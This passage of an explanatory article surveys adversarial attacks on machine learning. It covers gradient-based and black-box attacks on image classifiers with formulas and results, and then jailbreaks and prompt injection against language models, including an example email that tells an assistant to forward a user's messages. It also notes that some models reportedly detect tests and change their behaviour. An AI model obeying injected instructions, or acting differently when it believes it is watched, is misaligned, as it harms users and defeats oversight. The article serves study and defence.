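# Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Models and the Cost of Finding Vulnerabilities After Release

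## What is an adversarial attack on a machine learning model?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a trained machine learning model produce a wrong or forbidden output by giving it an input designed for that purpose. The input might be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a spam email padded with innocent words, or a request to a chatbot in a form its refusal training did not cover. The attack does not change the model. Researchers have studied these attacks for more than twenty years without finding a general defence.

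### Models, training and gradients

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in a picture or text as a list of numbers, combines them with its parameters, and produces a result. A program sets the parameters during training. It runs the model on many examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It also computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

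The same calculation works on the input. With the parameters held fixed, the gradient shows how the loss would change with each pixel of an image. Anyone who can compute this gradient can work out how to change the pixels to make the model err, and many attacks on image models use this method.

The two kinds of model that matter most here are classifiers and language models. A classifier sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, so it can only be wrong by choosing the wrong class, which is easy to check. A language model takes a text and predicts the next token, a short chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Repeatedly adding the predicted token to the text and running the model again produces an answer of any length. Before anyone can check such answers for errors, somebody has to decide which texts count as bad.

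### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is one that somebody deliberately built to make a model give an output that its developer or user did not want. A blurry photo that a classifier gets wrong is an ordinary error, because nobody made it to cause the mistake. For images, the older name is "adversarial example", and the change to the original is called the perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A classifier labels the original $x$ correctly but gives a different label to an altered copy $\tilde{x}$, although the distance between them, $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$, is so small that the two pictures look identical to a person.

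The perturbation can also be a physical object. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black-and-white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs.

Attackers can also target a model's training data or the model itself. In a poisoning attack, they tamper with the training data so that training produces a faulty model. In 2016, Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay within 24 hours, after users poisoned it through the conversations it kept learning from. In model extraction, attackers send a model many queries to work out its parameters or design, or to build a copy that behaves much like it. An adversarial input requires no control over training and doesn't extract anything from the model. Vassilev and colleagues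 point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can compute gradients on it.

### Goal, access and budget

The claim that a model resists attack means little unless the reader knows which attack. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what they can see and change, and what limits they face. These limits include the size of the permitted change and, as Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the number of queries and the computing power.

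| | Attack on an image classifier | Attack on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign | The model gives instructions that its training taught it to refuse |
| Access | The attacker has the parameters and can compute gradients | The attacker has an ordinary account, sends text and reads the answers |
| Budget | No pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255 | Any text of any length, for as many attempts as time, money and the account allow |

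The image column describes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters. The language-model column describes a black-box attack, in which the attacker does not. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to learn how a system fares against the strongest possible attacker. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection. For classifiers, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also build an adversarial input on another model whose parameters are public and then try it on the target. If it works there, the attack is said to transfer.

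The budgets differ even more than the access does. The limit of 8 steps in 255 is a common convention in image research. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the altered picture has to stay close to the original because replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog would change the label without being an attack. This limit has no obvious equivalent for language models. Instructions for a weapon are unwanted whatever text came before them, so an attacker may use any text. The defender of an image classifier can report what share of test images survives all known attacks within the limit, while the defender of a language model has no comparable limit to test against and can only report which attacks have failed so far. Rando and colleagues consider even the bounded image problem, which they call a "toy", largely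 unsolved.

Real attackers may not use any of the mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). The researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attacks on language models come in two main forms, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules by finding an input that produces an answer the model's safeguards should stop. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. For example, a woman might ask her AI assistant to summarise her inbox when one of the emails contains a line telling the assistant to forward her other messages to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, she may never notice.

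Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in which a database executes commands that an attacker has hidden in ordinary data. They call the email case "indirect" prompt injection because they also use "prompt injection" for cases where users override an application designer's instructions.

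The two forms call for different responses. A developer can close the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but the author of a malicious email may not have an account, and the account that carried out the attack belongs to the victim.

### From spam filters to image networks

The first practical target of adversarial attacks was the spam filter, although Tekeste and colleagues complain of a widespread belief that the field began in 2014 with attacks on image networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word in a message. One test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen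 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, missed only 93.

That recovery assumes, generously, that each side knows the other's exact costs and methods. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds with the spammer adding words to messages, it never settled. The filter learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The paper also describes a problem that has persisted in the field. A classifier's performance can fall quickly once it is in use because its opponents adapt to it, and the remedy at the time was to rebuild it by hand repeatedly.

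A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter and showed how a spammer could learn enough about a simple filter to attack it.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced gradient-based attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. They attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Against a linear classifier, which gives each keyword a fixed weight and sums the weighted counts, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker who didn't know the classifier's parameters did nearly as well after training a substitute classifier on just 100 files.

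The small neural networks (models made of layers of simple connected units) in the same experiment at first seemed much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues found that this was because of their own method. Over large regions the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost immediately. Once they added a term that made the malicious files look more like legitimate ones, the attack fooled the networks too. A failed attack may therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong model, which makes any security test hard to interpret. They still argued that designers should look for such weaknesses before their opponents do.

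In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the result that made the subject famous. Networks that recognised objects in photographs had recently become very good, and one would expect a tiny change to a picture to leave the answer alone. The team looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ assign a chosen label $l$:

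$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only requires the result to still be a valid picture of $m$ pixel values. For every network and every image they tried, the researchers found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original but that the network misclassified. In one randomly chosen set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich".

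Random noise did far less harm than perturbations built for a particular classifier. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read them. Perturbations built for that classifier, roughly a sixteenth as strong, reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets among the possible inputs, which random sampling around a picture will hardly ever hit. So a model can score very well on an ordinary test and still have an adversarial example close to every item in it.

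The altered inputs also fooled other models, though unevenly. Depending on the pair of digit classifiers, the second misclassified between 2% and 87% of the inputs built against the first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) later stressed that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so the depth of the new networks could not fully explain it.

### When a flaw can come to light

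A language model goes through several stages, and the developer has fewer options for repairing it at later ones. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up dangerous knowledge in the process. It has no refusals yet for a jailbreak to get around, but the developer can still decide what it will know by testing intermediate versions and removing material from the data. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such filtering can make a model generalise less well and recognise harmful content less reliably.

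Next comes safety training, in which people write good answers and compare the model's own answers. Further training then rewards the kind they preferred, including refusals of harmful requests. Many jailbreaks exploit gaps in this training by putting a request in a form that the safety examples did not cover. A developer who attacks the model at this stage can use the successful attacks in further training before any customer depends on the model.

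The next stage is testing before release, including red teaming, in which staff or invited outsiders attack the model to find its flaws. The developer can still retrain the model, add filters or postpone the launch. But Vassilev and colleagues caution that such tests may miss flaws that people with more time, resources or luck will find. A newer difficulty, reported in AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

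If a released model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can respond to a flaw by filtering requests and answers, watching for abuse, banning accounts and training a better version. Attackers may be exploiting the flaw in the meantime, and products that other firms have built on the model can inherit it. If the developer has published the parameters for download (open weights), it cannot take the copies back, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing requests. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers increasingly spread safeguards over training, deployment and later monitoring, so that a failure in one does less damage.

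Late discovery means that a flaw was already in the model at release and the developer learned of it only afterwards. This definition excludes some failures in use. If a customer connects a model to a company's email in a way that nobody foresaw, the weakness may lie in the combination, and no test of the model alone would have revealed it. Sometimes the weakness was in the parameters all along, but the technique that exploits it is newer than the model. Such a discovery is also late, but these cases are harder to judge because it is much less clear that anyone could have found the weakness in time.

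## How is an input altered to fool a classifier, and why does it work?

An attacker who has the parameters of an ordinary image classifier can find an adversarial input for it within minutes. The calculation is easiest to follow on a linear classifier, where it takes only multiplication and addition.

### A worked example

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a computer stores it as 3,072 numbers. Scale each number to lie between 0 and 1, and call them $x_1$ to $x_{3072}$. A linear classifier multiplies each number by its own weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant $b$:

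$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i$$

Say a positive score $s$ means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and one picture of a cat scores +1.5.

The attacker may change each number by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031. To pull the score down, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. One such change moves the score by about 0.0006, which is far too little to matter. But all 3,072 changes push the same way, so together they shift the score by

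$$3072 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.93$$

The score drops from +1.5 to −0.43, and the cat becomes a dog.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by the same 8/255. Most of the pushes cancel. The typical shift (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.035$$

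The score barely moves from +1.5. Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount in every value, but the deliberate change has about 55 times the effect because the attacker knew the sign of each weight. This helps explain why random noise did much less harm than computed perturbations in Szegedy and colleagues' tests.

### One step along the gradient

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Near any given picture, though, the gradient of the loss plays the same role. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into a one-line attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the fast gradient sign method:

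$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the correct label. $L$ is the loss of the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the picture, one number per input. The sign function keeps only each number's sign, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far every input moves. The method is called "fast" because it needs only one backward pass through the network. On a two-class linear classifier, it gives exactly the worst-case change from the worked example.

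The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, and a photograph that it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the "gibbon" label didn't come from a gibbon hidden in the perturbation.

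The example makes the method look more effective than it is in two ways. First, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change was too small to alter the picture's 8-bit representation, the whole numbers from 0 to 255 stored in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who had to send a file could not have used it. Second, a single step fails on many photographs. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method produced errors on around 63–69% of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with $\varepsilon$ anywhere from 2 to 32 steps on the scale of 255. Since a sixteen-fold increase in $\varepsilon$ hardly helps, the size of the step can't be the main obstacle.

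### Many small steps

The obstacle is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the attacker computes it. Further out the loss surface bends, and a large step in the original direction may lead nowhere useful. The natural remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent:

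$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\right)$$

$x^k$ is the picture after $k$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of one step, which is smaller than the total budget. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, such as all those that move no input value by more than 8/255. $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point if a step carries it outside the permitted set. When the limit applies to each input value, this means clipping any value that has gone too far. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limits and may repeat the run from several such points.

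Both methods have a targeted version, in which the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label $t$ instead of raising the loss for the correct label $y$. In the formula, the plus sign becomes a minus and $y$ becomes $t$. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, and found that the difference between one step and many becomes very large when the attack is targeted. The percentages give the share of attempts that reached a randomly chosen wrong label, however large the change had to be. The last column averages over successful attempts only.

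| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average change on ImageNet, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 42% | 51% | 2% | 16 |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 2.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner's search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5 |

When any wrong label counted as success, the one-step method also fooled the classifier on every ImageNet picture in the comparison, because Carlini and Wagner let it try different step sizes on each picture. So a single step is enough to make the classifier wrong, but it is hard to predict which of the 1,000 classes the classifier will choose instead.

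More steps also reveal weaknesses that a short attack misses. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures, 56.1% of pictures altered in one step, 50.0% of those altered in seven steps and 45.8% of those altered in twenty. An evaluator who stopped at one step would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

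Mądry and colleagues ran their multi-step gradient attack from 100,000 random starting points on individual pictures. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses, so a different starting point would have helped the attacker little. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their result is evidence about only that family of attacks, and a better search could still find an altered picture that all the runs missed. Evaluators now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, and count a picture as safe only if all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also use it in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and note that even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a network's true accuracy under attack.

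### The smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the worst damage within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. Szegedy and colleagues had already written the problem down that way, but the condition "the label must be $t$" is awkward for a gradient method, since the label stays the same over a whole region and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a quantity that changes smoothly:

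$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, and $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the last layer converts the scores into probabilities. The function $g$ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and from then on only the size of the change matters. The constant $c$ sets the balance between reaching the target class and keeping the change small. If $c$ is too small, the picture never changes class, and if it is too large, the search moves toward the target class without regard to the size of the change, so the attack looks for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds.

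The letter $p$ specifies how the size of the change is measured. In the worked example, $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any input, and changing the cat's classification takes a little over 6 steps out of 255 on every input. $L_0$ is the number of inputs altered, and it takes at least 75, each moved from one end of the scale to the other. $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and it takes about 1.35. A person would probably notice 75 glaring specks but miss a faint change spread over the whole picture. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each measure and declined to say which best matches human perception.

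On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's search needed to alter only about 410 of 89,401 pixels (less than 0.5%) to make the classifier choose a randomly selected target label. In another test, it could get a picture classified under any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. They also rounded every result to whole values from 0 to 255, so these were real image files, unlike the altered panda. They found that attacks like theirs worked better as the classification task became harder.

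Using the raw scores also let Carlini and Wagner's attacks defeat defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trained a network to give such extreme confidence that the gradients of its probabilities often rounded to zero in the computer's arithmetic, so gradient-based attacks could not use them to choose how to change the input. The raw scores still had usable gradients, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of the pictures they tried. The defence had made adversarial inputs harder to find but had not removed them. Biggio and colleagues had encountered the same kind of flat region, where gradients are close to zero, in their malware experiments a few years earlier.

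### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker without the model's parameters can rely on transfer, which works best when the two models make similar mistakes. To measure that similarity on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial inputs against a deep network and gave the ones that fooled it to a simple linear classifier. When the linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the network 84.6% of the time. Combining models did not help much either. A group of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, still misclassified 87.9% of the inputs built against one of its members.

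Attacks transfer less well between models that have learned differently. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate against seven-step attacks computed directly on it. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attacks were computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost the same as on unaltered pictures, when they were computed on a copy without adversarial training. An attacker therefore needs a substitute that resembles the target, including in its defences.

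The attacker can instead query the target itself. If the target returns scores, the attacker in the linear example can find the sign of every weight by raising each input slightly in turn and checking whether the score goes up or down. This takes 3,073 queries, one for the original picture and one for each input. Real methods use fewer. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) describes a local search that looks for the few pixels with the most influence, without computing any gradient. An attack that uses fewer queries than the picture has inputs cannot test each input separately, so it has to change many at once.

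*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports a test against a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. The service returned only its top labels with their probabilities, and the researchers didn't know the full list of classes. For one photograph, the top three labels all related to pandas, with probabilities above 95%. The researchers repeatedly altered the picture to lower the highest of those three probabilities, using only the returned probabilities to judge whether each change helped. In the end, the panda labels disappeared from the list and were replaced by labels related to the picture's local content.

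### Stickers and printed pictures

So far the attacker has controlled the exact numbers that reach the classifier. The attacker loses that control when the image is printed and photographed, because the printer, lighting, angle and distance all alter it. A finely tuned perturbation often still works despite these changes. OpenAI describes an adversarial photograph, printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a smartphone, in which a classifier labeled a washer as a safe.

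A perturbation is less likely to keep working when the viewpoint changes. *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition* (2024) reports results for MobileNetV2, a small image network. When the perturbation was built with repeated gradient steps, the network assigned the attacker's chosen label an average probability of 0.91 on the images used to build it, but only 0.01 on the test images. A perturbation designed to hold across views reached 0.76 on the test images, but only at a noise level twenty times as high. One-step perturbations did not exceed 0.01 on either set.

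Attackers who alter physical objects usually accept that the change will be visible. They confine it to a small area and alter that area as much as they like, as with the eyeglass frames and road-sign stickers already described. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, call these patch perturbations and list other changes that ignore the usual pixel limit, including rotation, warping and changes of colour. Withstanding every change of 8/255 does not show that a classifier can withstand a sticker, which can turn a few hundred pixels from white to black.

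### Many small effects adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks that recognise photographs well can still be fooled because they behave much like linear classifiers. They rejected the earlier view of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs are rare pockets scattered among the ordinary ones. Their explanation generalises the worked example. If a linear classifier has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this shift grows with $n$, and pictures have very many inputs. Networks aren't linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear pieces because those are easier to train.

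The main support for this view is the success of the one-step method, which treats the network as if it were linear. With a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it raised a deep network's error rate to 89.4%. It also raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture steadily along the attack direction, the scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer held over a long stretch. That fits a broad region of adversarial inputs much better than scattered pockets. It also helps to explain transfer, because the attack direction only has to be roughly the same for a second model. Carlini and Wagner later found with their own attack that the raw score of the target class also changed almost linearly between an original and its adversarial version, with a correlation above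 0.9.

Still, the linear account can't be complete. On a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the same limit beats a single gradient-sign step, but on real networks repeated steps do far better. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture. The formula $\varepsilon m n$ also takes the weights as given. The classifier's ordinary score is a sum over the same $n$ inputs, so it might grow with $n$ too, or training might make the weights smaller. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how $\varepsilon m n$ compares with the ordinary score, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

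If linearity is the cause, the flaw should be removable in principle. A linear classifier cannot keep its score constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different answers, but a network with at least one hidden layer can represent a function that does both. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the nonlinearity needed to resist attacks makes networks harder to train. They tried radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to a learned centre. Such a network still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, though its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%. It also generalised poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions went badly. Training a network on one-step attacks helped it resist those attacks, but Mądry and colleagues found that it gave no resistance to attacks with repeated steps when larger changes to the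 input were allowed.

### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of a classifier's weights reflect real patterns in the data. Training rewards a classifier only for being right. If a faint texture tends to occur in pictures of cats, the classifier will use it, even though no person would notice it or care if it changed.

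They made the idea precise for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

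$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pictures, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to $x$, and "inf" is the lowest value that any of those changes can produce. The constants $\rho$ and $\gamma$ measure how useful the feature is before and after the attack. A non-robust feature is useful before the attack but not after it.

Ilyas and colleagues made the case with an experiment on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They perturbed each picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat" despite no visible sign of a cat. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the network got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder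 version, they chose each wrong class by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would then get every ordinary photograph wrong, but the trained network still got 43.7% right.

The perturbations must have carried information about real cats, since it is hard to see how meaningless ones could have produced this result. It also suggests one reason attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data would pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original network.

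Some adversarial inputs don't fit the explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues, who themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran's work on perturbations that fool one network, fail to transfer to others and teach a new network nothing. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call such inputs adversarial bugs and propose a way to recognise them. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and check whether the perturbation changes the copies' answers too. If it does, it has probably altered a pattern in the data; otherwise, it exploits a quirk of the attacked network's parameters. Small perturbations often turned out to be bugs, while larger ones mostly altered data patterns. Bugs were also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the inputs specially built not to transfer returned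 to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial inputs kept the attacker's label.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They used a hardened network to rebuild the training pictures, aiming to leave only its robust features predictive of the label. They reported that ordinary training on these pictures gave good accuracy under attack, and took this as a sign that the weakness lies in the data. Crawford and colleagues repeated the procedure and attacked the resulting network with changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features.

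Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard for their usefulness. If they are as good as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they would be harder to remove, because a classifier that ignored whiskers would lose some of the information it uses to identify cats.

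On this account, more data and better accuracy won't remove the flaw, because nothing in ordinary training discourages fragile patterns that predict the label. The developer has to penalise those patterns explicitly and may lose accuracy as a result. This loss can sometimes be avoided. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile.

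### The geometry of high dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different question: of all possible pictures, how many would a network confidently call a cat? To find out, they began with random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. Repeating this many times gave them a sample of the network's "cat" region, most of which looks like noise to a person. They then estimated how many independent directions the sample spreads into. One of their two measures is the participation ratio:

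$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in the sample along one direction. The value of $d$ ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one line, to the number of inputs, when it is spread equally over every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, or about 20 by the other measure.

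A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every point, including photographs of dogs. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, the average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. The squared distance between two random pictures is about 512.

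The pattern extends beyond small classifiers to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. CLIP's input has 150,528 dimensions, and the region for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a dimension above 135,000. The region for a caption of random letters had just as high a dimension. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, and pictures in those networks lay further from the regions of other classes, as the geometric account predicts.

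This is a correlation, however, and training a network to resist attacks could shrink its regions as a side effect. The distances in the simplified model are also too large to explain real attacks. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, far less than 50. Real regions must come much closer to photographs than the ellipsoid does, and their dimension alone doesn't explain why.

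The geometric and linear accounts agree on the worked example. The pictures that score above any given threshold fill one side of a flat boundary, so the set extends in all 3,072 directions, whatever the weights are. The number of pixels cannot cause the problem by itself, because a person looks at the same pixels and isn't fooled. The classifier differs from the person in how much of the space it confidently assigns to "cat". Salvatore and colleagues conclude that training cannot make a network fully robust until the dimension of its regions shrinks towards that of human concepts. Even the most robust of the 18 networks was still far from that. The sampled pictures began to resemble the object only in the networks' lowest-dimensional classes.

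### Too many concepts in too few dimensions

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause inside the network. A layer often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions that represent these concepts then can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening one concept also disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in artificial settings that this interference is enough to create adversarial inputs. It could also explain why attacks on one network often work on another, if networks trained on similar data arrange their concepts in similar ways.

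Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and robustness in both directions. In very small models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they showed only the second effect, which leaves open whether reducing superposition in a full-sized network would make it robust. If it did, a robust network would need more capacity to represent the same concepts. That would fit a 2017 finding by Mądry and colleagues that small networks trained against strong attacks gave every picture the same label, while larger networks still learned to classify.

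## How do attacks on language models work?

Language models have gradients too, but an attacker can't follow them in small steps, because a token can only be replaced with a different token, not adjusted slightly like a pixel's brightness. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so for text it is only a rough guide to which replacements might help. Success is also harder to recognise, because somebody has to judge whether an answer breaks the developer's policy.

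### Deciding whether an attack worked

Early studies of jailbreaks searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. Researchers now usually ask another language model to judge the answer. Rando and colleagues object that many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that confuses the target may also confuse the judge. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through any harmful answers the judge overlooks. If the defence uses the judge itself as the filter, a perfect score is guaranteed. Human readers don't fully solve the problem, since few could tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work.

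It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. A user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it will get a harmful output, but has gained nothing. Since text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images, two teams that report attack success rates may have tried very different attacks. They may also have tested different versions of a model, because developers often update their models without announcing it. A model that refuses every request would pass most safety tests, so a defence also has to be judged on whether it leaves the model useful. This is hard to measure when people use a model for almost anything.

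Rando and colleagues argue that a language model can reveal the same knowledge in many forms. A user can split a forbidden request into several innocent questions, and then no single answer breaks the policy. This is their reply to the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model could refuse to give instructions for explosives in every context, while a classifier has to keep labeling cats as "cat" without ever giving dogs that label.

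Prompt injection is easier to score because testers can check whether the assistant took a specific action, such as sending a file to a stranger. The hard part is building a test environment with realistic email, websites and tools.

### Why a refusal can fail

Safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model still has the knowledge it picked up in pretraining. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusals fail and tested them on the leading models of the time. A bookshop's assistant that has learned never to reveal the ending of a detective novel can illustrate both reasons.

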